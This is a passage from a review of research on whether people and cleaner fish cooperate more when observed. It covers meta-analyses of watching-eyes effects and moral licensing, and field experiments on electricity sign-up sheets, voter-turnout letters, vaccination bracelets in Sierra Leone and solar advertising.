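Publication bias could inflate the average if journals reject studies that find no effect. Bradley and colleagues asked 61 researchers for unpublished data and ran two tests for missing small studies with weak results. Neither test detected such bias, and leaving out any single study kept the average between 0.135 and 0.144. But one of the tests assumes that the size of a result determines whether it gets published, when statistical significance usually matters more. Such tests are also hard to interpret when the true effects vary as widely as they do here.

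The meta-analysis leaves out many of the best-known reputation games, because an observability effect can only be calculated if some decisions are less observable than others. Bradley and colleagues cite as an example a 2002 game by Milinski and colleagues in which everyone saw every decision. Wedekind and Milinski's experiment has the same limitation. The average of 0.141 therefore does not measure whether people reward good records.

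### What makes the effect larger

The next table shows the features that made a significant difference when Bradley and colleagues tested them one at a time. The number of effects is in brackets.

| Feature | Larger correlation | Smaller correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Could the choice affect how others later treated the actor in the study? | Yes: 0.248 (24) | No: 0.119 (110) |
| Number of decisions | Repeated: 0.269 (25) | Single: 0.106 (94) |
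| Type of game | Social dilemma, such as a public goods game: 0.251 (26) | Bargaining, such as a dictator game: 0.119 (74) |
| Setting | Laboratory: 0.170 (99) | Elsewhere: 0.077 (35) |
| Observer | Someone who only watched: 0.352 (12) | No real observer: 0.100 (49) |

Reputation concern predicts the first two rows, since a good reputation is more useful when others can act on it and when there is time to benefit from it. However, these features tend to occur together. For example, public goods games often have several rounds, and players can respond to what they saw in earlier ones. When Bradley and colleagues analysed the significant features together, only repetition remained significant, and its confidence interval began just above zero (0.003 to 0.276). The meta-analysis therefore cannot show how much each feature contributes.

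In the last row, the correlation for fellow participants was only 0.154, significantly below that for people who merely watched. Bradley and colleagues had expected fellow participants to have the most influence because they can reward or punish. They suggest that close scrutiny matters, since in one of these studies the observers stood directly behind the participants. That explanation would also fit the null result from Lange and colleagues, whose listeners paid little attention, but 12 effects is a small sample.

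When only an experimenter was watching, the correlation was 0.200. This somewhat supports the suspicion that people in apparently anonymous games try to impress the experimenter, but the correlation was not significantly higher than when there was no real observer.

People give less credit for good deeds that others can see, which might limit the influence of observation. *Virtue Discounting* (2023) pooled experiments with 8,969 people, who rated actors' virtue at 72 on average for good deeds done in public and 82 for those done in private. This agrees with Bénabou and Tirole's argument that publicity makes generosity look less sincere.

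Bradley and colleagues searched for studies until March 2017. A more recent scoping review, *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons* (2025), also concludes that people generally cooperate more when others can trace their actions, especially if cooperating brings no personal gain. It describes the literature on shared resources without estimating a new average.

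### Why a picture of eyes is not a record

Bradley and colleagues classified 49 effects as coming from studies in which nobody learned anything about the participant. The most familiar of these studies are experiments that display a picture of eyes. The 49 effects had an average correlation of 0.100, compared with about 0.17 when other people learned what a participant did. The difference was not statistically significant, but the higher figure is the better estimate for decisions that are actually recorded.

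A picture of eyes cannot remember a refusal or tell anyone about it, so it does not change s, the chance that others learn of the act, in the inequality sV > c. Donors who judge that chance correctly should therefore ignore the picture. Researchers who expect an effect usually appeal to the evolutionary legacy hypothesis, as the economist Terence Burnham and the anthropologist Brian Hare called it. *No evidence that a range of artificial monitoring cues influence online donations* (2016) describes this as the idea that people have an evolved mechanism that responds to such cues as if their reputation were at stake.

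The experiments with pictures of eyes test whether a false cue of being watched can make people concerned about their reputation. Even if it cannot, people may still care a great deal about real observers.

### From the dictator game to the honesty box

The dispute began with an experiment, published by Haley and Fessler in 2005, in which participants in a dictator game gave more when they could see stylised eyes. *Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior?* (Dear, Dutton and Fox, 2019) reports the increase as 31%, or 55% when the eyes were easier to see. In *The watching eyes effect in the Dictator Game*, Nettle and colleagues (2013) considered the result important because the eyes were not very realistic and the experimenters had told participants they were anonymous.

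A year later, Melissa Bateson, Daniel Nettle and Gilbert Roberts tried the idea in a university coffee room, where people paid for drinks by putting money in an unattended "honesty box". People paid substantially more when a picture of eyes hung nearby than when a picture of flowers did. The researchers did not track individuals, so they could not tell whether more people paid or the same people paid more.

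In *Cues-of-Being-Watched Paradigm Revisited*, Carbon and Hesslinger (2011) reanalysed the study and tried to replicate it. They concluded that the results did not clearly support an effect of eyes.

Other researchers found effects only under certain conditions. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the psychologist Stefanie Northover lists studies in which pictures of eyes had an effect only on men, only on how people treated their own group, or only when shown briefly. One study found an effect only when few people were around, and another only when many were. She is rightly worried that the conditions differ from study to study and that researchers have rarely replicated them, because researchers who try enough subgroups will find an effect in some of them by chance.

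Northover and three colleagues published two meta-analyses of generosity in 2017. One examined how much people gave, across 26 experiments with 2,732 participants. The other examined whether they gave anything, across 27 experiments with 19,512 participants. Eyes and similar cues had no significant effect in either. In a companion paper on moral judgement, Northover, Pedersen and colleagues (2017) found no effect in four experiments of their own, while two small meta-analyses gave mixed results.

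Dear and colleagues object that the generosity analyses included two experiments conducted in darkness, where people may feel unobserved even when a picture of eyes is displayed. Another experiment was designed to show that eyes do not make people more generous to outsiders. Including such studies could obscure an effect that occurs under other conditions. Northover acknowledges that her analyses did not test the conditions proposed in earlier studies.

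### Do eyes prevent bad behaviour?

Dear and colleagues suspected that pictures of eyes deter bad behaviour more reliably than they encourage generosity. They argued that being seen to litter or steal nearly always damages a reputation, whereas giving more than expected may not improve it. They pooled 15 experiments on behaviour such as littering, lying and bicycle theft, and reported that the pictures reduced the risk of antisocial behaviour by 35%.

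This figure is a reduction in the odds. If 40% of people litter without the eyes, about 30% litter with them, so the risk falls by a quarter.

The estimate also depends on the statistical model. Across all 15 experiments, a model that allows the true effect to differ between settings gives a 35% reduction in the odds, but a model that assumes a single true effect gives 12%. The second model puts about half the weight on one study, a campaign against dog fouling by the charity Keep Britain Tidy. The first model is more suitable because the results differ so much, but its confidence interval is wide, from a 10% to a 53% reduction.

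Two of the paper's tests deserve little confidence. One correction for publication bias produced a correlation of −0.99, which would mean that pictures of eyes almost completely determine whether people misbehave. The table of individual experiments also contains p-values above 1, which are impossible. Dear and colleagues seem to have put negative numbers into a formula that requires positive ones. This error does not affect the pooled odds.

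In some of the experiments, the signs had words as well as eyes. A sign used to prevent bicycle theft carried a police logo and a warning to thieves, "We're Watching You". Someone reading it could reasonably suspect a hidden camera, so the sign may have worked by making people believe they were more likely to be caught.

### Does the effect need a field setting?

In *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect* (2022), Nettle defends the coffee-room study against books that describe it as a failed finding. He proposes that pictures of eyes work when people face a real decision, do not know they are in an experiment, have few other people around them, and would otherwise seldom behave well. Participants in a laboratory dictator game know researchers are studying them, and many give generously even without a picture, so adding one can change little.

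Nettle knew of no direct replication of the coffee-room study, though he said he might have missed some, and he does not discuss Carbon and Hesslinger's. He cites successful field studies of other behaviour, including donations in a Japanese tavern and the dog-fouling campaign. But Dear and colleagues counted the same campaign as slightly unfavourable to eyes. Fouling fell by between 44% and 50% both where the posters hung and in neighbouring areas without them, so the campaign looks successful when fouling is compared before and after the posters went up, but not when the two kinds of area are compared.

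Some studies outside the laboratory have also found no effect from pictures of eyes. For *No Support for the Watching Eyes Effect*, Manesi and Pollet dropped 540 letters in 13 Dutch neighbourhoods and found no evidence that pictures of eyes influenced whether people returned them. Lennon, Grant and Montrose (2017) likewise found no increase in donations in a field experiment, reported in *Stylized and Photographic Eye Images Do Not Increase Charitable Donations*. Nettle could reply that such studies did not meet all four of his conditions, particularly if many people would have helped anyway. To make his account testable, researchers would need to decide before an experiment what counts as a low rate of good behaviour.

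A larger set of studies offers little support for a sharp division between settings. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *How do eye cues affect behaviors?*, collected 216 effects from 91 articles and found a small overall effect. For yes-or-no decisions, their estimate implies that pictures of eyes would raise the share of people who behave well from 50% to about 56%. In studies that measured how much people did, the effect was 0.117 standard deviations. The effect did not differ significantly by type of experiment, how long the eyes were visible or the kind of behaviour. The lack of a significant difference between kinds of behaviour also counts against the idea that eyes deter bad behaviour better than they encourage good behaviour.

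An effect as small as 0.117 standard deviations would explain much of the confusion, because a two-group experiment would need about 2,300 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is nearly as many as Northover and colleagues had in all 26 of their experiments on amounts given. *No effect of 'watching eyes'* (2021) reports a failed replication with 355 participants, enough to detect the effect found in an earlier study but not one this small. In the same experiment, people who made their choice in public felt more observed but gave no more than the others.

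### Experiments since 2025

*Watching eyes effect on prosocial behaviours* (Lv and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments. Pictures of eyes increased giving in dictator games, both in the laboratory and online, but made no difference in the ultimatum game, the trust game or the Prisoner's Dilemma. Players in those three games also have to consider how a partner will respond, so a picture may influence them less.

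In *Imagined eye cue increased altruistic behavior toward charity instead of stranger*, Lv, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that imagining eyes made people more generous to a charity but not to a stranger. Participants felt more observed, but this did not explain why they gave more. Lv and colleagues suggest that the eyes reminded people of their own standards. If so, an effect of eyes would not necessarily be evidence that people were concerned about their reputation.

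The most recent study, *Revisiting the Watching-Eyes Effect in the Ultimatum Game* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found no benefit. Its two online experiments had 260 and 256 participants. One player proposed how to split 10 yuan, and if the other refused, neither got anything. The screen showed either a cloud or the Eye of Horus, an ancient Egyptian symbol.

In the second experiment, 75% of proposers who saw the eye offered an equal split, compared with 89% of those who saw the cloud. This was the only significant difference, and it was in the opposite of the predicted direction. It may well be due to chance, since six comparisons would produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time. Proposers offered slightly more than half on average whichever picture they saw, so the game was poorly suited to detecting an increase in generosity.

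### Behaving worse after a good deed

Observation can also give people more freedom to behave badly after they have done something good. Moral licensing is the psychologists' term for behaving less morally after a good deed than one otherwise would. One explanation is that the deed reassures people about their own character. Another is that it earns them a good reputation, which a small lapse will not destroy.

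Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, pooled 115 experiments with 21,770 participants to compare these explanations. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much less morally people behaved after a good deed than a control group did.

| Was anyone watching? | Effects | Participants | Average | Corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
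| No | 70 | 15,313 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Others were present but not directly watching | 38 | 3,138 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Yes | 11 | 546 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

The correction matters because this literature shows clear signs of bias. The average effect was 0.26 in published experiments and only 0.02 in unpublished ones. An earlier reanalysis, *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, had reduced the overall effect to −0.05 or 0.18, depending on the method.

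These figures compare people who had just done something good with people who had not, so they do not show that people behave worse when observed. Observation could improve the behaviour of both groups while widening the gap between them. The pattern resembles that of the Zurich students who helped less once their visible score rose above 4.

The evidence for licensing under observation is weak, because it comes from only 546 people and the corrected estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.79. The experiments with an observer may also have differed from the rest in other ways. A direct test would randomly assign people to do either a good deed or a neutral task, and to be either observed or unobserved. Rotella and colleagues add that the same observer should be present for both decisions, since a new one would not know about the good deed.

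## Field evidence from services, energy, voting and health

Field experiments can show how reputation affects people who do not know they are being studied. Most vary whether others will find out what someone does. Van Apeldoorn and Schram instead varied the record of the person asking for help, because they knew of no clear field evidence that people reward good records.

### Asking strangers for a free service

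Their experiment took place in an online community whose 5.5 million members provide a free service to travellers. They do not name the community or the service because the community prefers not to take part in research. They created eight profiles, two each for Dutch women, Dutch men, Israeli women and Israeli men. In each pair, one person had provided the service but never used it, and the other was new to the community.

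Each profile had ten references, and the wording was almost identical within each pair, except that travellers called one person a very good provider and friends called the other a very good person. Both seemed likeable, but only one had a record of helping strangers. In May 2013, van Apeldoorn and Schram sent requests from these profiles to 189 randomly chosen members.

| | Record of helping | No record |
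|---|---|---|
| Requests sent | 96 | 93 |
| Any reply | 53% | 41% |
| Immediate yes | 28% | 13% |
| "Maybe" | 10% | 10% |

A record of helping more than doubled the share of requests that members accepted at once. If we treat the requests as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 15-point difference is about 4 to 27 percentage points.

They were not fully independent, however. The community bans fake identities, so each profile used the name and photograph of a different real person, and the comparison rests on four pairs of people. The helper did better in three pairs, by 13 to 26 percentage points. In the fourth pair, the Israeli women, the newcomer did slightly better (26% against 21%). Van Apeldoorn and Schram assigned people to profiles at random and photographed them from a distance, but with four pairs, one unusually appealing person could still affect the result.

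The community's webmaster deleted the profiles after a few days, which probably lowered the reply rate. It should not have affected the comparison much, because the requests alternated between profiles.

Members might have wanted to reward past help, but they might also have trusted an experienced provider more, an explanation that van Apeldoorn and Schram leave open. They might even have favored someone who already provides the service because they hoped to use it themselves on a visit to Amsterdam, which would be direct reciprocity.

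The newcomers had never refused anybody, so the experiment compares a good record with an empty one and does not show whether people punish refusals or excuse justified ones. These members helped newcomers less readily than proven helpers, whereas the strategy that usually won in the first image-scoring simulation helped both equally readily.

Van Apeldoorn and Schram also looked for upstream reciprocity, but members who had often received the service were no more likely to accept a request.

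### Names on a sign-up sheet

The review *Helping in humans and other animals* argues that one key paper that is said to demonstrate indirect reciprocity in the real world shows only that people care about their reputation, not that others reward them for a good one. The same caution applies to all the publicity experiments below.

*Powering Up with Indirect Reciprocity in a Large-Scale Field Experiment* (Yoeli and colleagues, 2013) describes work with a Californian electricity company on a programme to prevent blackouts. Customers who joined let the company install a switch that turns down their air conditioning when demand is dangerously high. This benefits everyone on the grid, but participants have to tolerate some warm afternoons.

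The researchers delivered letters to residents of 15 homeowners' associations and posted sign-up sheets in shared areas, usually by the mailboxes. Some sheets asked for a name and flat number, while others asked only for a code that did not reveal the resident's identity to neighbours. Among 1,408 residents whose letters described the programme as a public good, 8.8% of those with named sheets signed up, compared with 3.0% of those with coded sheets.

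| Residents | Code only | Name and flat number |
|---|---|---|
| In blocks of flats (582) | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| In row houses or individual homes (826) | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| Owners (1,015) | 2.4% | 9.9% |
| Renters (393) | 4.5% | 5.9% |

Yoeli and colleagues had predicted both patterns. People in flats meet their neighbours more often, and owners expect to keep the same neighbours for longer, so both groups have more to gain from a good reputation. Owners and renters differ in many other ways, but the patterns became stronger when the researchers controlled for ethnicity, missed payments and past electricity use.

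A third test only partly fits the theory. Another 1,005 residents received letters that did not mention the public good. The theory predicts that publicity should matter less for them, since nobody has reason to disapprove of a neighbour who ignores an ordinary offer. Using named sheets instead of coded ones did raise sign-ups by less, 2.5 points compared with 5.8, although the difference was not quite significant. But sign-ups on the named sheets were almost the same whether the letter mentioned the public good (8.8%) or not (8.6%). The difference came from the coded sheets, where 3.0% signed up with the message and 6.1% without it. If the message worked by making participation more admirable, it should have raised sign-ups on the named sheets.

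Yoeli and colleagues also offered some residents $25, which raised participation by only about 0.9 points. They calculate that the company would have had to pay $174 to match the effect of publicity. This assumes that every extra dollar raises participation as much as each of the first 25 did, which is doubtful. A payment large enough to notice might have done better, or it might have discouraged people who wanted to appear generous.

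### Telling the neighbours who voted

Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008), in *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*, tested four letters that put increasing social pressure on people to vote. According to J-PAL's summary, *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout in the United States*, they sent one of the letters to each of 80,003 Michigan households 11 days before the August 2006 primary election. Among registered voters in another 99,999 households that received no letter, 29.7% voted.

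| Letter | Increase in turnout (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Appeal to civic duty | 1.8 |
| The same appeal, with notice that researchers were studying who voted | 2.5 |
| The same appeal, with the household's own voting record | 4.9 |
| The same appeal, with the household's and neighbours' voting records | 8.1 |

The last two letters also promised an updated list after the election. The neighbours' letter had a very large effect for a piece of post, about as large as a visit from a canvasser. Some of the 8.1 points came from recipients who would have voted after any reminder, or after seeing their own record in print. The best estimate of the effect of neighbours finding out is the 3.2-point difference between the last two rows, though this also includes the effect of learning how often people nearby vote.

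Voting records were already public in Michigan, but the letters made neighbors much more likely to see them.

Rogers, Green and colleagues (2017), in *Social Pressure and Voting*, tested similar letters in a far more heated contest, the 2012 vote on whether to remove Wisconsin's governor. A campaign group selected 664,020 likely supporters of the governor's opponent and sent letters to all but a randomly chosen 5%. Turnout was already 65.4% among those who were not sent a letter, and the letters raised it by only 1.0 percentage point.

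Many recipients of the Wisconsin letters would have voted anyway. The letters had almost no effect on people who, based on past behaviour, had more than an 80% chance of voting, but raised turnout by 3.6 percentage points among those with a 40% to 60% chance. That is still less than half of the Michigan effect, so the different mix of voters cannot fully explain why the Wisconsin effect was smaller. The Wisconsin letters also competed with a lot of other campaign material. They left out the original headline about what would happen if neighbours knew whether the recipient voted, and did not promise an updated list.

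### Bracelets for vaccinated children

Publicity usually comes with reminders and new information. *Social Signaling and Childhood Immunization* (Karing, 2024) used a control condition designed to remove them. Karing worked with Sierra Leone's health ministry and 120 public clinics, where children should receive five vaccinations in their first nine months. In clinics without bracelets, 57% of children received all five on time, defined as within two and a half months of each due date.

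She randomly assigned each clinic to one of four conditions:

- Clinics in the control group gave out no bracelets.
- In the "Signal at 4" clinics, children received a yellow bracelet at their first vaccination and exchanged it for a green one if they completed the first four on time.
- In the "Signal at 5" clinics, they received the green bracelet only after completing all five on time.
- In the remaining clinics, parents chose yellow or green at the start and the colour never changed, so it revealed nothing about later vaccinations.

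The uninformative bracelet was as colourful as the other bracelets and as likely to remind parents of the clinic, and nurses replaced it at the same visits. If parents had responded only to receiving a bracelet, it should have worked as well as the others.

Surveyors collected records for 4,897 children. Signal at 5 raised the share who received all five vaccinations on time by 13.3 percentage points compared with no bracelet, and by 10.5 points compared with an uninformative bracelet. The uninformative bracelet therefore accounts for only about 3 of the 13 points. Signal at 5 also raised timely completion of the first four vaccinations by 10.3 points, although parents would not receive the green bracelet until months later, so the bracelet did more than remind parents of the fifth visit.

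Signal at 4, by contrast, had no clear effect. It made vaccinations about as visible as Signal at 5 did, so visibility alone cannot explain the difference. Karing suggests that parents may have admired completing the fifth vaccination more than the fourth. Perhaps people also found it hard to tell whether a yellow bracelet meant neglect, since they would have to know the child's age and when each vaccination was due. If so, parents who missed the fourth vaccination had little reason to fear disgrace.

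The design does not rule out pride as an explanation. A green bracelet gave parents a token of achievement as well as something to show the neighbours, while the uninformative bracelet did not mark any achievement. Giving some parents a green certificate to keep at home would separate pride from the wish to be seen. The failure of Signal at 4 suggests that a token is not enough by itself, but completing four vaccinations may have felt like less of an achievement.

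The effect of Signal at 5 lasted but shrank. Compared with the control clinics, the share of children with all five vaccinations, on time or not, was 9 percentage points higher at 12 months and about 5 points higher at 24 months, though the later difference was only marginally significant. Surveyors could not find roughly three in ten of the children they returned for, mostly because families had moved, but Karing found no sign that this biased the results.

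Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation that took part in the original trial, reports in its *Best Bets Quiz* that it has been helping the ministry extend the bracelets to 245 clinics since 2023. A new randomised trial is testing which signals best keep children coming in their second year and encourage parents to accept new vaccines, such as the malaria vaccine.

### Advertising a chance to look green

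Households that buy electricity from a neighbour's solar panels have no visible sign of it, unlike those with panels on their own roof. In *Peer-to-peer solar and social rewards*, Carattini, Gillingham and colleagues (2024) tested whether people would take more interest in such a scheme if they could show off their participation. They placed Facebook and Instagram advertisements for a solar company in two Massachusetts cities. Half the advertisements mentioned "green reports" that customers could share online.

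According to the study, these reports increased interest, measured by clicks on the advertisement and not purchases, by up to 30%. That figure applies only to the early part of each campaign, when Facebook was showing the advertisements to the people most likely to respond. Carattini and colleagues chose where the early part ended by looking at a graph of the results, and they found no effect in the later part. Over the whole period, according to the 2022 working paper, about 1.4% of viewers clicked, and mentioning the reports raised this by 0.06 percentage points, or about 4% of the original rate.

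Even the 4% estimate is less precise than it appears. The advertisements reached about 68,000 accounts, but the analysis has 176,546 observations, so it evidently counts many people more than once. The wording of the advertisements also changed more than just visibility. In 2018, they promised tools for connecting with like-minded neighbours and friends, which might appeal to people who want company more than admiration.

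### Comparing the sizes of the effects

How large these effects seem depends on whether they are measured in relative or absolute terms. Publicity nearly tripled participation in California, an increase of 6 people in every 100. The neighbours' letter in Michigan had a larger absolute effect, 8 people in every 100, although it raised turnout by only about a quarter.

If we convert the results to correlations, the measure used in Bradley and colleagues' meta-analysis, and assume equal groups, the correlation is about 0.12 for the Californian sheets, 0.11 for Signal at 5 (compared with the uninformative bracelet) and 0.09 for the neighbours' letter. It is 0.01 for the Wisconsin letters and less than 0.01 for the solar advertisements. The average outside the laboratory in the meta-analysis was 0.077, so even the best-known successes are only slightly above average.

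People also respond to publicity only where others approve of the behaviour. Yoeli and colleagues cite two laboratory experiments in which players' contributions to a shared pool were visible to partners in a later game. Contributions were high in the United States but not in Romania, where players did not penalise those who had contributed little. In Sierra Leone, 79% of communities named parental negligence as a main reason for missed vaccinations, so the bracelets appealed to an existing norm.

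### Why people respond to publicity

People may cooperate more when others are watching because they expect future help, fear shame, learn what others approve of, or want to think well of themselves. The field experiments narrow down these explanations but don't isolate any of them.

Expected help could plausibly explain the California result, since the effect was concentrated among long-term neighbours. But long-term neighbours also live with each other's respect or disapproval for longer, which could produce the same pattern even if they never did each other favours. To test for expected help, researchers would need to follow the people who signed up and see whether neighbours lent them tools or looked after their children more often.

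Shame and pride are easier to tell apart, because experimenters can publicise only good behaviour or only bad. The Michigan letters listed both voters and non-voters, and the Californian sheets exposed anyone whose name was missing, at least to a neighbour who checked. The bracelets mainly publicised success, because people found yellow ones hard to interpret. Signal at 5 still had a large effect, so the threat of public disgrace does not seem to be necessary.

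Learning is hard to rule out when people whose behaviour is published can also see what others did. Both kinds of sheet showed residents roughly how many neighbours had signed, but only the named sheets showed which ones. A resident who saw a respected neighbour's name might have concluded that the programme was worthwhile. Karing checked for a similar effect and found no evidence that the bracelets changed how parents valued the vaccines themselves.

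Self-image might explain why some effects outlast the publicity. Wisconsin voters who had received a letter in June were 0.4 percentage points more likely to vote in November, although they received no more of these letters. Rogers and colleagues obtained records from the Obama campaign and its allies and found that extra campaigning could not account for this. Some people may have come to see themselves as voters, while others may have remembered that their neighbours could look them up. But in a study of Dutch churches cited by Carattini and colleagues, visible collections raised donations only temporarily.

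### Resentment, shame and avoidance

In Michigan, the neighbours' letter cost $1.93 for each extra vote, compared with about $20 for canvassing. But many households telephoned to ask the senders to take them off the mailing list, and two of the researchers later advised campaigns not to use the letter.

In Wisconsin, Rogers and colleagues counted 2,162 emails and other messages to the campaign group, about one for every 300 households. The researchers could read only some of the messages, and those were indignant. The letters produced roughly 6,600 extra votes, or about three for every message received. Postage and printing cost $52 per extra vote, which excludes the critical press coverage and the time of staff who could not keep up with the messages. Most people who dislike a letter never write to complain, so the number of messages is probably a poor guide to how many people were upset.

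Publicity can make people worse off even if nobody complains. In the earlier example from Bénabou and Tirole's model, with motives spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a cost of 0.8, full visibility raised the share who help from 20% to 70%. The helpers seem 0.15 more generous than the average person, and the other 30% seem 0.35 less generous. These gains and losses in esteem cancel out, since 0.7 × 0.15 equals 0.3 × 0.35.

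People who help only because others can see them give up 0.8 and gain an average of 0.55 from their own wish to help, so they lose an average of 0.25, apart from any change in esteem. Publicity is worthwhile overall only if each additional act of help brings others more than 0.25. A vaccination surely does, but a vote in an uncontested primary may not. The benefit must be larger if people suffer more from looking bad than they enjoy looking good. Even when the total is positive, those who refuse are worse off, and some may have had a good reason that a missing name does not reveal, such as a medical need for air conditioning.

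People can also avoid situations in which others would judge them, for example by calling to leave a mailing list. In California, some residents may have been willing to join the programme but not to post their names beside the mailboxes. The experiment could not count them because it measured only the net change in sign-ups.

Avoidance would have been most harmful in Sierra Leone, if parents whose children were behind on vaccinations had stayed away from the clinic rather than accept another yellow bracelet. This does not seem to have happened widely, since Signal at 5 raised the share of one-year-olds with all five vaccinations from 69% to 78%. But parents have a strong reason to visit a clinic whatever colour the bracelet is. Shoppers have much less reason to walk past a charity collector, and they can use another door. Researchers can measure avoidance by warning a random half of people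 that someone will ask them to give, and comparing how many from each half turn up.

Yoeli and colleagues acknowledge that privacy has to be weighed against the benefits of publicity. They suggest applying the same pressure to organisations, for example by making businesses disclose their carbon emissions, which would not expose individuals' private conduct.

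## Evidence from animals and young children

The adults in these field experiments could work out what a neighbour would think of a missing name and gossip about it afterwards. The bluestreak cleaner wrasse (*Labroides dimidiatus*), a small reef fish, has no language but still behaves better when others are watching.

### Cleaner fish and their clients

Larger fish, called clients, visit a cleaner fish's territory to have their parasites eaten. A cleaner may have 2,000 of these interactions a day. Cleaners prefer the client's protective mucus to its parasites, however. Eating mucus harms the client, so biologists count it as cheating. A bitten client often jolts, which other clients waiting nearby can see.

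In the wild, clients waiting for a cleaner fish nearly always invite it to inspect them if they saw its last interaction end peacefully, and do so least often if they saw it end in conflict. Bshary and Grutter (2006), in *Image scoring and cooperation in a cleaner fish mutualism*, tested this in an aquarium with three compartments. A client in the middle could see a cleaner on each side through one-way mirrors. Each cleaner had a model of a client fish, but only one model had mashed prawn on it. Cleaners spent an average of 250 seconds of the ten-minute trial with the prawn-covered model and 20 seconds with the bare one.

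Clients spent significantly more time near the cleaner that was feeding in both the original experiment and a repeat a year later, each with 14 clients. A 2016 review, *The Origin of Social Evaluation, Social Eavesdropping, Reputation Formation, Image Scoring or What You Will*, points out that the clients may have been avoiding a stranger that might cheat rather than seeking out a cleaner they had seen cooperate. The experiment also could not show how clients respond to cheating, because a model cannot jolt.

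To test the cleaners, Bshary and Grutter replaced clients with plates, each carrying two fish flakes and two pieces of prawn. Cleaners prefer prawn, so prawn stood for mucus and flakes for parasites. When a cleaner ate prawn, the experimenters removed the plate. In the test condition they also removed a second plate nearby, as if a watching client had left. A cleaner that ate two flakes and then a piece of prawn got three items in all. If it stopped after the flakes, it could move to the second plate and eat three items there, for a total of five.

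The 12 cleaners in this condition left the prawn on the first plate in a median of 7 out of 20 trials. The median was 1.5 for 12 other cleaners, whose second plate stayed no matter what they did to the first. Cleaners clearly responded to the rule, but they still took the prawn in most trials.

### The same tests with real fish

The cleaners might simply have learned a feeding task that had little to do with clients. Pinto's (2015) thesis, *Adjustments of levels of cooperation in cleaner wrasse Labroides dimidiatus*, presents experiments in which every client was a live fish. She and her colleagues first published these experiments in 2011.

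Researchers put 15 cleaner fish with a client for ten minutes each with and without another client visible in the next tank. The cleaners spent about as long with their clients in both conditions. With a bystander in view, however, clients jolted significantly less often, and a smaller share of the cleaner's mouth contacts caused a jolt. This suggests that the cleaners were feeding more honestly, not just less. They did this immediately, without training, though they could have learned it on the reef before the researchers caught them.

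The results for bystanders were less clear-cut. Each bystander could watch a cleaner with a parasitised client on one side and a cleaner with a parasite-free client on the other. The longer a cleaner worked on its parasitised client, the less time bystanders spent near it (a correlation of −0.88 across ten pairs). This is the opposite of what Bshary and Grutter found with models. Pinto and her colleagues explain that longer interactions also contained more jolts, and that bystanders were avoiding cleaners that caused many jolts.

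That is plausible, but interaction time and jolts were so closely correlated (0.92) that data from ten pairs cannot separate their effects. Bystanders may have been avoiding busy cleaners. If they did respond to jolts, it was to the number rather than the rate, so a cleaner that worked for a long time and occasionally cheated would have looked worse than one that hardly worked. Pinto thinks this makes sense on a reef, where a bystander usually sees only the end of an interaction and so cannot judge the rate.

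In later experiments, Pinto found that cleaners served their current client better when the bystander was a more valuable source of food. Some wild cleaners also exploit bystanders by stroking small local clients with their fins, which seems to attract larger visitors, and then biting the visitors.

### Choosing a partner is not the same as rewarding one

A client that prefers an honest cleaner benefits immediately. Suppose that any cleaner removes parasites worth 3 points to the client, but a cheating one also takes mucus worth 2. Choosing the honest cleaner leaves the client with 3 points instead of 1. In the donation game, by contrast, a donor who helps a stranger for having a good record loses 1 point and recovers it only if somebody else later helps the donor.

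Biologists distinguish indirect reciprocity from reputation-based partner choice, which Milinski lists as a separate mechanism. Bshary and Grutter described the case of cleaner fish as a simple form of indirect reciprocity. Pinto, whose thesis Bshary supervised, calls it "indirect pseudoreciprocity" because the client's choice is self-serving. Her label is better, since the client gives up nothing to help anyone. She knew of no evidence for full indirect reciprocity in any species other than humans.

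The main theoretical objection to image scoring is that discriminators damage their own scores by refusing bad recipients. This objection does not apply to partner choice. Most clients cannot cheat a cleaner, so a client that swims away from a cheating cleaner usually has no score to damage. Clients also need no further incentive to be choosy.

The cleaner's position is much closer to that of a donor who knows that others are watching. It gives up a preferred bite now because a bystander may respond to what it sees. Cleaner fish therefore show that being watched can increase cooperation without indirect reciprocity, as long as observers have their own reasons to prefer cooperative partners. The same could be true of some human results, such as van Apeldoorn and Schram's, if trust explains the preference for experienced providers.

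Bshary and Grutter suggest that partner choice evolved first. In their account, bystanders began to watch others for their own benefit, which made it advantageous to behave well in front of them, and self-sacrificing help for strangers could develop only after that. This would ease a difficulty in the 1998 models, where a lone discriminator among defectors gains nothing, because a lone client that watches cleaners before choosing one benefits immediately. But nobody has shown the later step, from choosing good partners to making sacrifices to reward them, in any animal other than humans.

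### How cleaners learn to behave

A cleaner fish has thousands of interactions a day, so it can learn from experience what happens after it bites a client. It doesn't need to understand that the bystander is forming an opinion.

Wismer, Pinto and colleagues (2014), in *Variation in Cleaner Wrasse Cooperation and Cognition*, found that experience probably affects how cleaners respond to bystanders. After failing to reproduce the published plate-test results with cleaners from small, isolated patches of reef, they compared ten adults from those patches with ten from a large continuous reef nearby. Only the fish from the continuous reef left more prawn uneaten when a bystander plate was present.

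Young cleaners from both kinds of reef performed about equally well, and better than the adults from patch reefs. This suggests that cleaners in a simple social environment either never develop the behaviour or lose it. However, all the adults in each group came from a single site, so some other difference between the two sites could explain the result. The patch-reef adults also failed an easier test with only one plate, where they took the prawn sooner than a fish eating at random would. They may therefore have had trouble resisting prawn whether or not they had an audience.

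Cleaners can also learn from one another. *Juvenile cleaner fish can socially learn the consequences of cheating* (2020) reports experiments in which young cleaners ate more of the less preferred food after watching adults feed from model clients that fled when cheated.

### Other animals with an audience

Many animals behave differently when others are near, but often for reasons unrelated to gaining a reputation for cooperation. *Being watched*, a 2019 review of human research, separates the effect of believing that someone is watching from social facilitation, in which the mere presence of others improves performance. *Audience presence influences cognitive task performance in chimpanzees* (2024) examines how well chimpanzees solve problems in front of others, so it is weak evidence about whether they want to seem generous.

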